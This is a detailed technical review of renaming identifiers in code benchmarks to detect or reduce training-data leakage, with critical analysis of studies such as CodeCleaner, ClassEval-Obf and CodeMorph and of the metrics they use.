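Renaming a method that Python or its standard library calls by name can cause an immediate error or silently change what the program does. If a tool renames `__init__`, the line `Folder(files=[10])` fails at once. If it renames `__eq__`, Python falls back on checking whether two variables refer to the same object, so two separate folders with identical contents are no longer equal. A thread whose `run` method has been renamed starts, does nothing and ends normally.

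### What breaks silently

Programs sometimes refer to a field or method by a string containing its name, and a tool that renames only identifiers does not change these strings. Python's `getattr` function, for example, looks up a field or method whose name is given as a string. The call `getattr(folder, "folders", [])` returns the field's value if the field exists and an empty list otherwise. After the tool renames the field to `var4`, the call always returns the empty list, and the inner folders are left out of the total.

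Keyword arguments cause a similar problem. In the worked example, a call that still used `files=` would raise an error, because the constructor no longer has a parameter of that name. But some constructors accept any keywords and look them up later, with code like `options.get("files", [])`. Such a constructor would accept `var1=[10]` without an error and create an empty folder.

Field names can also end up in a program's output. Programs often save objects by serialising them, which means converting them to text or bytes. The expression `json.dumps(vars(folder))` writes each field name next to its value, so after renaming, the output contains `var3` instead of `files`, and a program written for the old format can't find the data. If a model has to predict that output, the correct answer changes too, and the tester must recompute it.

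Mahmud and colleagues list other ways a program can inspect itself, such as the `locals()` function, which returns the current local variables by name. Some frameworks also use the names in a class. Pydantic, for example, uses field names to check incoming data. A renaming tool could change matching strings as well, but it can't easily distinguish the field name `"files"` from the same word in a message to the user.

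Running the tests again is the main safeguard, and ClassEval has enough tests per class to make it a fairly good one. But a line that no test runs can still contain a mistake. Cao and colleagues illustrate a change of naming style, from `num_attributes` to `numAttributes`, on a function from scikit-learn. In the last version they print, the function sets `numAttributes` but a later condition still reads `num_attributes`. Python evaluates that part of the condition only when a row contains data, so the code would run on empty rows and crash on the first non-empty one. The mistake is easy to overlook, though it is probably in the figure and not in their tool.

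### Renaming the task description

The model also reads a description of the task, which has to use the new names. The description of the example might be "`total_size` returns the combined size of the files in a folder and in all the folders inside it." Changing `total_size` to `method1` leaves this sentence clear, but replacing every word that is also an identifier would produce "the combined size of the var3 in a var5 and in all the var4 inside it", which is nonsense.

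In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time. A TLA+ task comes with a configuration file that lists, by name, the properties that an automatic checker should test. Their tool renames every identifier in the description except lowercase words and the names of TLA+ modules, and it renames even those if the configuration file refers to them. This rule prevented damage to 45 descriptions, but it left much of the original vocabulary in place. Of 219 subject-matter names whose words appeared in the original text, 199 still had those words in the text after renaming.

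A description can also omit a name that the tests require, as Bisharat and colleagues found in 78 of their 111 tasks. One configuration file requires a property called `TypeOK`, which the description never mentions. A model may guess that name because it is conventional in TLA+. After renaming, the file requires `Octvcq`, so even an otherwise correct solution fails, whether or not the model had memorised the original. ClassEval largely avoids this problem because its skeletons supply the names. Testers who rename other benchmarks should check that the prompt includes every name the tests use.

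The renamed code also needs checking. Bisharat and colleagues started with 146 system specifications and kept the 111 whose renamed versions passed both the TLA+ parser and the checker. Discarding the failures is sensible, but the renamed benchmark may then have a different mix of tasks from the original.

### Translating answers back

A tester can run a model's answer against renamed tests, as in the worked example, or translate the answer back into the original names and run the original tests. Translation is useful when the tests are hard to rename. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for agents, which work on a project through a series of commands. The translator shows the agent a renamed project and converts each command back to the original names before running it on the real project. It records which substitutions it has used and reverses only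 those, so it is less likely to change a word that the agent wrote for another reason.

Translating a model's answer back to the original names can hide signs that the model remembered the original class. Suppose a model has to write `method2` in the renamed class and, from memory, writes `self.folders` where the class now has `self.var4`. The answer fails the renamed tests, but it passes if the tester first translates it back, because `self.folders` is already the correct original name. It is therefore better to search the answer for old names before translating it.

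*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) replaced 5, 10 or 19 names in a library and sorted the agent's handling of each into four groups: it used only the new name, only the old one, both, or a name from neither set. This sorting distinguishes a model that falls back on memory from one that is confused. A pass rate can't make that distinction, and it was uninformative in this experiment anyway because heavily renamed answers often failed to load.

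### Renaming compiled Java

Java programmers have long used renaming tools, mainly to make their products harder to copy. These tools usually work on the compiled program instead of the source text. Guardsquare's *ProGuard manual* describes one of the best known, which gives classes, fields and methods short, meaningless names. ProGuard leaves libraries and entry points unchanged. Entry points are the places where outside code starts or calls the program, and the developer has to list them.

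Compiled Java avoids some of Python's problems. A compiled file records the class, method name and argument types for each method call, so the tool doesn't have to guess what kind of object `folder` is. Java also keeps fields and methods in separate namespaces, so a field and a method can safely share a name. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a method called `first` and a field called `index` both become `b`.

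This reuse makes the changes harder to track. Queyrut and colleagues renamed 51 projects with ProGuard and two similar tools, yGuard and Allatori, to test whether models could recover the original names. Their map gives every class, method and field its own number, because the name alone doesn't identify it. In one project, the method `registerGoals` in the class `SoldierZombie` calls the method of the same name in its parent class, `PazZombie`. Both methods became `i`, but they have separate entries in the map.

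Reflection in Java causes a problem similar to that of `getattr`, because a program can look up a class or method by a name in a string. ProGuard recognises certain fixed patterns, such as `Class.forName("SomeClass")`, and updates the string. It can't do this if the program reads the name from a configuration file, so the developer has to mark that class as an entry point. Guardsquare explains that when a program fetches a field with `getField("myField")` and the class is unclear, ProGuard lists the candidates and leaves the decision to the developer. Guardsquare also warns that serialisable classes, enumerations and callbacks may need extra rules.

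ProGuard can save its map, reuse it on a later version of the program and take new names from a word list, according to Guardsquare. A companion program, ReTrace, uses the map to restore the original names in error reports. If the line numbers are missing and several methods share a new name, ReTrace lists the possible original names, according to Guardsquare's *Open-source Technology*.

Renaming identifiers in compiled code has a drawback for leakage tests. The tester must then decompile the program to give the model source code. Compiling discards the comments and decompiling changes the layout, so a change in the model's score may not be due to the new names alone.

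### Choosing the new names

Le and colleagues used four kinds of replacement name in ClassEval-Obf, their renamed edition of ClassEval. Synonyms are a milder fifth option. Two names from the `Folder` example could change as follows:

| Kind of name | `total_size` | `files` | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | `method1` | `var3` | Removes the meaning, keeps the role |
| Visually ambiguous | `lIl1I` | `lI1lI` | Removes the meaning and makes names hard to tell apart |
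| Borrowed from another field | `glucagon_d6` | `adrenaline_fd` | Adds an irrelevant meaning |
| Misleading | `count_folders` | `owner_names` | Adds a false meaning |
| Synonym | `overall_size` | `documents` | Keeps roughly the same meaning |

Placeholders are the most neutral way to remove the meaning from names, but they also erase the connections between names. Classes called `Order` and `OrderItem` become `class1` and `class2`, which no longer shows that they belong together. Chen and colleagues preserve such connections by replacing parts of names. They turn `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite` and replace `Query` with `Ledger` in every other name that contains it. They also keep the usual capitals and underscores, so a class name still looks like a class name.

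Visually ambiguous names mix characters that people confuse because they look alike, such as a lowercase L, a capital I and the digit 1. A language model receives tokens, not shapes, so it probably struggles instead to copy and distinguish long strings that have nearly the same tokens in nearly the same order. A lower score with these names may partly reflect copying errors.

Names from another field, such as medical terms in a banking program, are easier to tell apart. They may still distract a model, but they don't suggest what the code does, whereas misleading names suggest the wrong behavior. In Le and colleagues' example, a function that adds up numbers is called `compute_max`. A model that relies on the name will get the wrong answer even if it has never seen the program, so these names are a poor choice for measuring leakage alone. They are better suited to testing whether a model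 checks names against code. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) used a subtler version with human readers. It took real identifiers from public code, with all the names in a snippet drawn from the same subject area, which makes the false impression more consistent.

Replacing names with synonyms should do the least damage to a reader's understanding, but automatically chosen ones are often inaccurate. For example, Cao and colleagues change `new_data` to `advanced_data`. "Advanced" can mean "new", but here it suggests a different kind of data. Their tool also excludes words that Python already uses, such as `while` and `open`. In whole classes it renames at most three variables because the online thesaurus is slow, so a large class keeps most of its original names. Mahmud and colleagues take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of related words, and use five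 random letters when they find nothing suitable. Bisharat and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, for meaningful new names. This produced 77 valid tasks, compared with 111 for random names.

Le and colleagues generate new names by fixed rules, so a class always receives the same names and other researchers can reproduce the results exactly. But a published set of renamed classes can leak just as the original did. Chen and colleagues avoid this by drawing new names for every run.

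### Renaming ClassEval in practice

In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues used placeholder names on ClassEval to study code that is correct in one place and wrong in another. For example, adding two status values with `+` is reasonable in many programs, but it is a bug in a class that stores each status as a separate binary digit and needs `|` to combine them.

To create such bugs, the team took 410 ClassEval methods and blanked out selected parts, such as a condition or all the operators. They then asked four models to fill the gaps, giving them each incomplete method and its requirement but not the rest of the class. A model that had memorized the published solution could have restored the original code, leaving no bug to study. To prevent this, the team renamed every identifier in the code and wherever it appeared in the requirement text, changing `state` to `var_0`, for example. The models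 then had to rely on the requirement and the remaining code.

The team then restored the original names in the answers and ran each answer inside the full class. They also compared each answer's syntax tree with that of the original solution to make sure that the answer differed at the blanked-out spot. This produced 3,683 pieces of code with bugs that only appear in context.

The team renamed identifiers again when they asked the same four models to adapt this code to its class. Each prompt contained the requirement, the faulty code and the surrounding class, without the method being adapted or any method that calls it. The best model succeeded 56% of the time. The team did not report a run with the original names, so the study doesn't show how often the models would have repeated the published solutions without renaming. Renaming may also have made some tasks harder, especially those in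 which the model has to replace a wrong variable or method with the right one.

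## The case for renaming from text overlap and model familiarity

The first argument for renaming rests on text overlap and model familiarity rather than test scores. If a model does well on a program because its training data contained the same text, a tester can weaken that advantage by changing the text. The overlap ratio measures how much of the program still matches a training corpus word for word, and a familiarity score measures how well a model predicts the program. If renaming lowers both, its supporters conclude that it has reduced the effect of the leak.

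Cao and colleagues made this case in 2024 with CodeCleaner, a toolkit that alters programs automatically. They published a revised version in October 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 version unless stated otherwise.

### CodeCleaner's operators

CodeCleaner has eleven operators for Python, each making one kind of change. Five alter a program's structure by swapping the branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition, turning `for` loops into `while` loops or the reverse, looping over positions in a list instead of its elements, reordering conditions joined by `and` or `or`, or shuffling the methods of a class. Two alter its style by making quotation marks, spaces and brackets uniform or by switching names between forms like `num_attributes` and `numAttributes`.

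Cao and colleagues call the other four operators "semantic". One adds catch-all parameters (`*args` and `**kwargs`) to a method. Another adds a decorator (a line above the method) that measures the method's running time or memory use. A third copies methods inherited from a parent class into the class itself, and the last renames variables.

The renaming operator looks up synonyms with wordhoard, a Python library that queries online thesauruses, then replaces every occurrence of the old name in the syntax tree. One new name can break up a long match. In a function from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, changing `new_data` to `advanced_data` broke up a match that ran over three lines.

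The study does not test class-level renaming. Its only "class-level operator" shuffles methods without renaming anything, and its renaming operator changes at most three variables in a whole class.

### From 41% to zero in two steps

The same scikit-learn function, which turns rows of data into text, shows how quickly the overlap ratio can fall. Its code matches The Stack in two blocks, one in the opening lines and one around an `if` statement near the end.

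Cao and colleagues first changed the naming style of three variables, for example from `current_row` to `currentRow`. The overlap fell from 40.98% to 20.78%, even though the new names consist of the same words as the old ones. They then negated the condition of the later `if` statement, which writes a question mark if a value is missing and otherwise encodes the value. This put the encoding branch first and reduced the overlap to zero.

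The steps are so large because the search tool from *Data Portraits* accepts only exact 50-character matches, so a single missing underscore eliminates the match for a whole stretch. The 200 matching characters in the original make up four such stretches, and 20.78% corresponds to about two. The final version scores the same as a function written from scratch, although a programmer who knew the original would recognise it at once.

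### Overlap in methods and classes

In a larger test, Cao and colleagues drew 384 methods, averaging 21 lines, from The Stack. The median overlap was 92% rather than 100%, probably because the tool misses some text at the start and end of each method and covers only the part of The Stack that StarCoder trained on. Individual operators lowered the median to between 48% and 63%. Applying all of them together lowered the mean from 87% to 22%.

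Renaming contributes less to these figures than it appears to. Cao and colleagues made the formatting uniform before applying any other operator, and that alone lowered the median from 92% to 63%. No other operator lowered it by more than another 15 points. Most of the effect measured for any single operator therefore comes from formatting changes, such as replacing double quotation marks with single ones, which few people would expect to stop a model from recalling a program.

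For whole classes, the team sampled 324 of the 2,032 classes they could import from scikit-learn, pandas and NumPy, three of the most widely used Python libraries. The average class had 164 lines, more than three times the ClassEval average. Applying all eleven operators together lowered the mean overlap from 66% to 32%.

The best single operator lowered the median from 78% to 41%, and shuffling the methods lowered it to 50%. The drop from shuffling is surprisingly large, because moving a method leaves its own text intact and can only break stretches that run from one method into the next. If the team prepared the classes in the same way as the single methods, the uniform formatting probably caused much of that 28-point drop too.

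Full class-level renaming would lower the overlap much further than three synonyms can. For example, the vending machine's restocking method has 137 characters, not counting spaces. With placeholder names, the longest stretch that matches the original is the 21 characters of `return True` and `return False` at the end. Because no 50-character stretch matches, the renamed method has no measurable overlap.

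That zero follows from the definition of an exact-match ratio, which must fall when someone changes enough of the text. This happens regardless of what a model remembers, because computing the ratio does not involve a model. The ratio is a good check that a renaming tool has removed the copied text, but the renamed method is still a semantic duplicate of the original. *Data Portraits* mentions the same weakness in plagiarism detection, where people could use an open detection tool to avoid being detected.

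Cao and colleagues can reply that the exact text matters to a model. A model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a prompt that differs from the memorized text should be a weaker cue for the rest. This is plausible, especially in completion tasks, where the model has to continue code that may be in its training data. But the overlap ratio cannot test this claim, because it compares texts and does not measure how a model responds to them.

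### Familiarity scores

To measure the effect on models, the team used Min-20% Prob, which is calculated from only the worst-predicted fifth of the tokens. They tested CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, StarChat-beta, WizardCoder-15B and a StarCoder model fine-tuned on instructions. All four date from 2023, and all but CodeLlama derive from StarCoder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated models would be.

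The table shows the average change over the four models. A positive number means that the code became less familiar.

| Change to the code | Single methods | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a decorator | 0.502 | 0.282 |
| Rename variables | 0.348 | 0.281 |
| Switch naming style | 0.108 | 0.022 |
| Add catch-all parameters | 0.106 | −0.044 |
| Convert loops | 0.073 | 0.001 |
| Swap branches | 0.060 | 0.040 |
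| Loop over positions | −0.016 | −0.024 |
| Reorder conditions | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Make formatting uniform | −0.049 | −0.029 |
| Shuffle methods | – | 0.062 |
| Copy inherited methods | – | −0.263 |

Renaming had one of the two largest effects on both single methods and classes. A difference of 0.281 means that the typical probability of the worst-predicted tokens fell by about a quarter, which is a large drop for renaming three variables in a 164-line class. The effect was similar across models, ranging from 0.236 for CodeLlama to 0.325 for WizardCoder.

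Renaming had a much weaker effect in Java. On 384 classes, it reduced text overlap from about 98% to 81% but lowered model familiarity by only 0.088, about as much as swapping branches did.

Text overlap is a poor measure of how familiar a model is with code. Switching the naming style halved the overlap for the scikit-learn function, but it hardly changed how well the models predicted the code in whole classes.

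### Why some changes made code more familiar

Copying inherited methods into a class made it considerably more familiar to all four models. The copied methods came from the same well-known libraries, so the models had probably trained on them too. Cao and colleagues similarly explain a slight rise in overlap by noting that the insertion breaks up some of the original text but brings in more text that matches the corpus. The added code may also help a model predict the rest of the class, because it uses many of the same fields and naming conventions.

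Uniform formatting also made code slightly more familiar, presumably because conventional code is easier to predict. The figures for looping over positions and reordering conditions are negative because the team applied both operators to code that was already uniformly formatted. For single methods, both figures are closer to zero than the figure for formatting alone, so the operators themselves made the code a little less familiar.

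The catch-all parameters `*args` and `**kwargs` had opposite effects on methods and classes. Cao and colleagues suggest that these parameters are rare in single methods, where they interrupt a remembered pattern, but common in larger pieces of code.

### Unfamiliar or merely odd

The decorator result is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. A decorator leaves a method's body unchanged, so a model that has memorised the body still has nearly all of the original text to work from. Yet adding a decorator lowered familiarity as much as renaming did for classes, and more than renaming did for single methods.

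A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a method has 100 tokens, and the 20 that the model predicts worst have a log probability of −3 each. Its Min-20% score is −3. A decorator then adds five surprising tokens with a log probability of −6 each. The worst fifth now consists of 21 tokens, the five new ones and 16 of the old, and the score becomes

(5 × −6 + 16 × −3) / 21 = −3.71

The score has dropped by 0.71, although the model predicts every original token exactly as well as before.

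Renaming can lower the score in the same way. To a model, `advanced_data` would be an odd name for a list of new data even in a program that was not in its training data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem when they warn that their semantic operators may make code strange to a model.

Min-20% Prob is particularly sensitive to new names. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Are AI Coders Snitches?* that the first use of a variable's name tends to have a low probability in both seen and unseen code. That makes sense, because the programmer could have chosen many other names. The score therefore gives most weight to the tokens that renaming changes.

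### Renaming seen and unseen code alike

Cao and colleagues renamed only code that the models had probably seen. Testing whether renaming hides signs of training also requires renaming unseen code and checking whether the difference between seen and unseen code shrinks.

Li and colleagues did this with single functions. They collected 9,600 functions in Python, Java and C++, half from published training corpora and half from GitHub code written after the start of 2024. They then tested how well various scores, computed with eight code models, could separate the two halves. The scores separated them poorly to begin with. On the Python functions, perplexity had an average AUC of 0.612 and Min-20% Prob had 0.604, where guessing gives 0.5.

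Li and colleagues replaced identifiers in Python functions with synonyms and tested how well perplexity separated seen from unseen functions on StarCoder2-7B. Renaming only the seen functions lowered the AUC from 0.608 to 0.548, but renaming both sets left it near 0.6. If renaming had removed a trace of training, the AUC should have fallen in the second test too. The new names seem to have made both sets less predictable by a similar amount, so the drop in the first test may not show that renaming hides leaked code.

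This undermines the inference that a lower familiarity score means the models no longer remembered the code. It doesn't prove that they still remembered the renamed functions, because the original difference between seen and unseen functions may have had little to do with memory. The unseen functions were newer and used newer libraries, which could make them harder to predict.

Li and colleagues' data suggest that the age of the code matters a great deal. They compared the same 600 seen functions with three sets of unseen ones. Perplexity's average AUC was 0.578 with the original unseen functions, 0.629 with functions from late 2025 and 0.738 with functions from 2026. The models also stayed the same, so the increase must come from the newer code. Renaming variables leaves many signs of a program's age in place, including its calls to libraries, and these may have kept the AUC near 0.6.

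### Whether names carry a trace of training

Some evidence suggests that names help reveal training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a competition to detect training code and includes a system called SERSEM, which gives more weight to long identifiers, comments and text strings than to predictable syntax. SERSEM reached an AUC of 0.79 on two StarCoder2 models and beat the competition's baselines in all five languages. This supports Cao and colleagues' view that names are worth changing. However, SERSEM also uses signals from inside the model, so its result does not show how much the identifiers contributed. A tool that renames only identifiers would also leave the comments and strings for a model to recognise.

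*Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) bases its detector on nearly the opposite assumption, that a model's predictions on training code stay stable under small changes, including renaming. If that were generally true, renaming would do little to stop recall. But the detector's average AUC was only 0.565 in Li and colleagues' tests, which is weak support for the assumption.

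Code may still be detectable as training data after its variables are renamed. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, tested this in reverse by fine-tuning eight models on Java code with renamed variables and then showing them the original versions. Familiarity scores still identified most of the originals as training code. Renaming weakened detection noticeably in some small models but barely in the two largest, which had seven billion parameters each. Fine-tuning leaves stronger traces than ordinary training, and all eight models are tiny by current standards, but these results give no reason to expect renaming to work better on large models.

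Cao and colleagues' better reply is that their operators also affect model performance, which fell by an average of 19% in the 2025 version of their study. That agrees in part with the group's earlier *Concerned with Data Contamination?* (2024), in which renaming lowered scores but some structural changes raised them. *CodeMorph* (2025), which presents a later rewriting tool for several languages, reports lower accuracy overall on code completion, though not in every case. These results measure how well models perform tasks, so they are more relevant to benchmark scores than overlap or familiarity is. But the 19% is an average over operators that do much more than rename, and a model may do worse on altered code simply because the code is harder to read.

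## The case for renaming from scores on renamed classes

The second argument for renaming is based on test scores. If a model solves fewer tasks after someone changes the names in a class, the old names must have been helping it. Supporters of renaming think that names often help the model recall memorised answers, and that the lower score is therefore closer to its real ability.

Most of the evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who released ClassEval-Obf in October 2025. They relied mainly on output prediction, which suits this argument well because a model only has to follow the code on the given input, and consistent renaming doesn't change any of the steps. A summary of a class, by contrast, should get worse without names, because names convey the class's purpose.

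### The output-prediction experiment

Le and colleagues wanted programs that take some effort to follow, so they selected them by cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through code. Code with no branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1. They kept 37 ClassEval classes that scored at least 15. They also kept 96 solutions from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, that scored at least 6.

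For each ClassEval item, the team gave the model the whole class and a test with question marks in place of the expected value, and prompted it to simulate the program step by step and then fill in the value. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, with the original names and with four kinds of replacement. They report running every item five times. The table gives Pass@1 in per cent.

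| Benchmark and model | Original | Placeholder | Ambiguous | Borrowed | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| ClassEval: Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| ClassEval: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| ClassEval: Llama 4 Maverick | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
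| LiveCodeBench: Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| LiveCodeBench: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| LiveCodeBench: Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Thirty-one of the 32 scores with new names are lower than the original score. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick's score on ClassEval, which rose from 81.1% to 83.4% with placeholders. On average, placeholders lowered the four models' scores by 3.7 points on ClassEval and 7.0 on LiveCodeBench. Visually ambiguous names lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, by about 9 and 14 points.

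The larger falls on LiveCodeBench support the memory explanation. Competition programmers use very short names, with a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in ClassEval. A name like `n` or `a` carries little information, so a model should lose little when that name is removed. If lost information alone explained the falls, they should have been smaller on LiveCodeBench.

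But short names are also easy to copy and tell apart. Errors in copying the longer replacements could lower the score even if the model recalls memorized code as well as before. Some LiveCodeBench names are informative too, such as `makeSmallestPalindrome`, a function in the study.

### How many classes a fall represents

Each of the 37 classes is worth 100/37, or 2.7 points. GPT-4o's fall of 6.4 points with placeholders therefore equals about 2.4 classes. Llama 4 Maverick's rise equals less than one class, and DeepSeek V3's fall of 20.7 points with ambiguous names equals nearly eight.

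Suppose that renaming turned three right answers into wrong ones and no wrong answers into right ones. If new names made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of all three going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so a fall of that size could easily be chance. For eight changes in the same direction, the probability is under 1%, so DeepSeek V3's large fall is probably real. Repeating each item five times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for having few classes.

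Scores fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparisons are not independent. Each original score is the baseline for four of them, so one original score that was high by chance would produce four apparent falls. Still, the average change was negative for all four models on both benchmarks, and it is unlikely that all eight baselines were high by chance. Renaming probably lowers these scores, but the ClassEval data are not enough to determine by how much.

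The published percentages also don't quite fit the description of the experiment. Five runs of 96 programs make 480 attempts, but every LiveCodeBench score in the table is a whole number out of 147, converted to a percentage and cut off after the first decimal. Some ClassEval scores, such as 90.0%, don't match any whole number out of 185 attempts. The team may have scored individual test cases. If so, the sample is larger than it seems, but test cases from the same class share its names and logic, so they add less evidence than the same number of new classes would.

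### The old-output check

Le and colleagues looked for recall directly, because a lower score alone does not show that a model was recalling answers. They had GPT-4o write new inputs for each program that would change the correct output from the published one. They dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as True and False, because a model could match the published output by luck. They then asked each model to predict the output for the new input and counted the answers that matched the published output.

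Suppose a published test passes `[3, 1, 2]` to a function that adds up a list, and expects 6. The new test passes `[5, 1, 2]`, so the correct answer is 8. A model that answers 6 may have recalled the published value.

On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. With ambiguous names, each did so for 5. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so for 2 and Llama 4 Maverick for 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench.

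The sharp drop in recall of the old outputs is the study's strongest evidence that names can act as cues, because the code in each comparison does the same thing and only the names differ. Some matches with the old outputs could be ordinary slips, since a model that overlooks a small change to the input will also produce the old output. But slips should become more common when the names are harder to follow, and the matches became rarer.

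The check may also miss a good deal of recall, because it detects memory only when a model gives a stored answer instead of following the input. In the original benchmark, the input matches the stored answer, so the cue is stronger and nothing contradicts that answer. Le and colleagues do not report how many programs remained after filtering, which makes the counts hard to turn into rates. They also did not run the check with placeholders, the most neutral kind of replacement.

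On ClassEval, renaming had hardly any recall to remove. With the original names, DeepSeek V3 gave two old outputs, GPT-4o gave one and Llama 4 Maverick gave none. After renaming, all three gave none. A likely reason for the low recall is that ClassEval's expected values sit in its test files, which fewer people have reason to copy than the sample inputs and outputs on competition sites. Those sites print the samples beside each problem and often prescribe the function's name, so the name and the answer appear together wherever people discuss the problem.

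The clear evidence of recall comes from short competition programs, which weakens the case for class-level renaming in particular. On ClassEval, Llama 4 Maverick lost 9.1 points with ambiguous names even though it gave no old outputs. DeepSeek V3 gave two and lost 20.7 points.

### Lost recall and lower scores

If lost recall caused the lower scores, the names that removed the most recall should have cost the most points. On LiveCodeBench, the opposite happened. Misleading names removed more recall than ambiguous ones but did far less damage to the scores:

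| Model and names | Old outputs | Fall in Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ambiguous | 13 → 5 | 14.2 points |
| GPT-4o, misleading | 13 → 2 | 0.6 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ambiguous | 9 → 5 | 23.8 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick, misleading | 9 → 3 | 4.7 points |

GPT-4o gave 11 fewer old outputs when the names were misleading, but its score on the original inputs fell by only about one answer. It could evidently work out most of the answers it might otherwise have recalled. Similarly, Magar and Schwartz found that a much older model memorised test items with little effect on its score.

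The four kinds of replacement also allow a rough upper limit on the role of memory. For each model,

fall in score = points lost with recall + points lost to the difficulty of the new names

All four kinds of replacement remove the original names, so each should lower the score by about the same amount through lost recall. If so, that amount can't be larger than the smallest of the four drops in score. On ClassEval, the smallest drop was 4.4 points for Qwen3-Coder, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for DeepSeek V3, while Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with at least one kind of replacement than with the original names. On LiveCodeBench, the upper limits on the effect of lost recall range from 0.6 to 4.8 points.

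These limits are probably somewhat too low, because the smallest of four noisy numbers tends to be an underestimate. They would also not hold if some of the new names made a program easier to follow than the originals did. Even so, under these limits, memory accounts for only a few points, and for almost none of DeepSeek V3's 20.7-point fall.

Le and colleagues have another reason for suspecting memory. They print an example in which GPT-4o works through a program with its original names and again with ambiguous ones, taking the same steps and reaching the same correct result, 7.0. They argue that if the reasoning is stable but the overall score falls, the model may not have been reasoning in all the original cases. However, an example that succeeds under both sets of names doesn't show why other cases failed. In those cases, the model might have mixed up two similar names. Since the prompts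 required step-by-step reasoning, the team could have checked the failed answers for such mistakes, but they don't report doing so.

### Summaries of renamed classes

Renaming lowered scores most for summaries. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference from 1 to 5, and the team converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Whole class, score before and after | Single methods, change in points | LiveCodeBench, change in points |
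|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | −21.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 87.2 → 72.1 | −6.3 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | −4.3 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | −7.9 | +0.7 |

The four models scored within 1.5 points of each other on whole classes with the original names, but 18 points apart after renaming. With names like `MinesweeperGame` in the code, even a model that understood little of the logic could write a good summary. Renamed classes therefore distinguish better between models that can infer a program's purpose from its structure and models that depend on its names.

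Scores on LiveCodeBench changed little because the structure of a short algorithm often shows what it does. The body of `makeSmallestPalindrome` compares characters from opposite ends of a string and writes the smaller one in both places. The models described the function correctly whatever its identifiers were called.

These results are weak evidence of leakage. A model that describes `class1` method by method may be accurate and still get a low grade, because the reference summary states a purpose that is no longer explicit in the renamed code. Renaming would have the same effect on a class that had never been published. Le and colleagues mostly interpret the summary results this way too, as evidence that models infer a program's intent from its names. GPT-4o both wrote summaries and graded them, which is a weakness, but bias towards its own summaries can't easily explain why its scores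 fell the most.

### Does ClassEval-Obf mitigate leakage?

Le and colleagues report that most differences between scores on the original classes and on the renamed classes in ClassEval-Obf lie within 3–7%. They treat these small differences as confirmation that the new benchmark mitigates leakage through names.

The range of 3 to 7 points fits the averages per model better than the individual results. Averaged over the four kinds of names, scores fell by 3.8 points for GPT-4o, 6.2 for Qwen3-Coder, 6.7 for DeepSeek V3 and 2.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only six of the 16 individual results are falls within that range. Seven are rises or smaller falls, and three are larger falls.

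A small difference in scores after renaming has several possible explanations. The model may have had no stored answers to recall. It may have recalled them despite the new names, in which case the renaming failed. Or the renaming may have prevented recall, but the model could work out the answers anyway. The old-output check suggests that there was little recall on ClassEval to begin with, which would leave too little to show that renaming removes it.

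The argument is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study, where falling scores are evidence that models had relied on memory. If large falls show that renaming exposes leakage and small falls show that it mitigates leakage, almost any result would support the benchmark. A better test would compare classes known to have leaked with similar classes that have not. If renaming mitigates leakage, it should shrink a model's advantage on the leaked classes.

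Le and colleagues also say that ClassEval-Obf reduces inflated performance gaps. If that means gaps between models, their output-prediction results do not support the claim. The best and worst models were 16.0 points apart on the original classes and 14.7 to 18.0 points apart on the renamed ones, depending on the kind of names. Placeholders did not change the order of the four models, but ambiguous names moved DeepSeek V3 from second place to last. Anyone using ClassEval-Obf to rank models should therefore report which kind of names they used.

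### Known leaks and heavier rewriting

Le and colleagues did not establish which programs their models had trained on. *CodeMorph* avoids that uncertainty by testing the 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoder on files from The Stack, the published dataset StarCoder was trained on. The team selected 100 files, 20 each in C/C++, Go, Java, Python and Rust. They removed one, three or five lines at a time from the original files and from rewritten versions, then asked StarCoder to restore them. The files had no unit tests, so people judged whether each completion did the same thing as the missing code.

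The rewriting goes far beyond renaming. A GPT-4 model applies changes from a list of 26, such as adding unused variables, splitting loops or moving a condition into a new function. It first tries to rename the functions, then the variables, and then makes up to 15 rounds of other changes. After each change, a program checks that the code still compiles or has valid syntax, and three other models vote on whether it behaves as before. People then checked the final versions and found four wrong ones in Java and up to three in each of the other languages. The team had these rewritten again.

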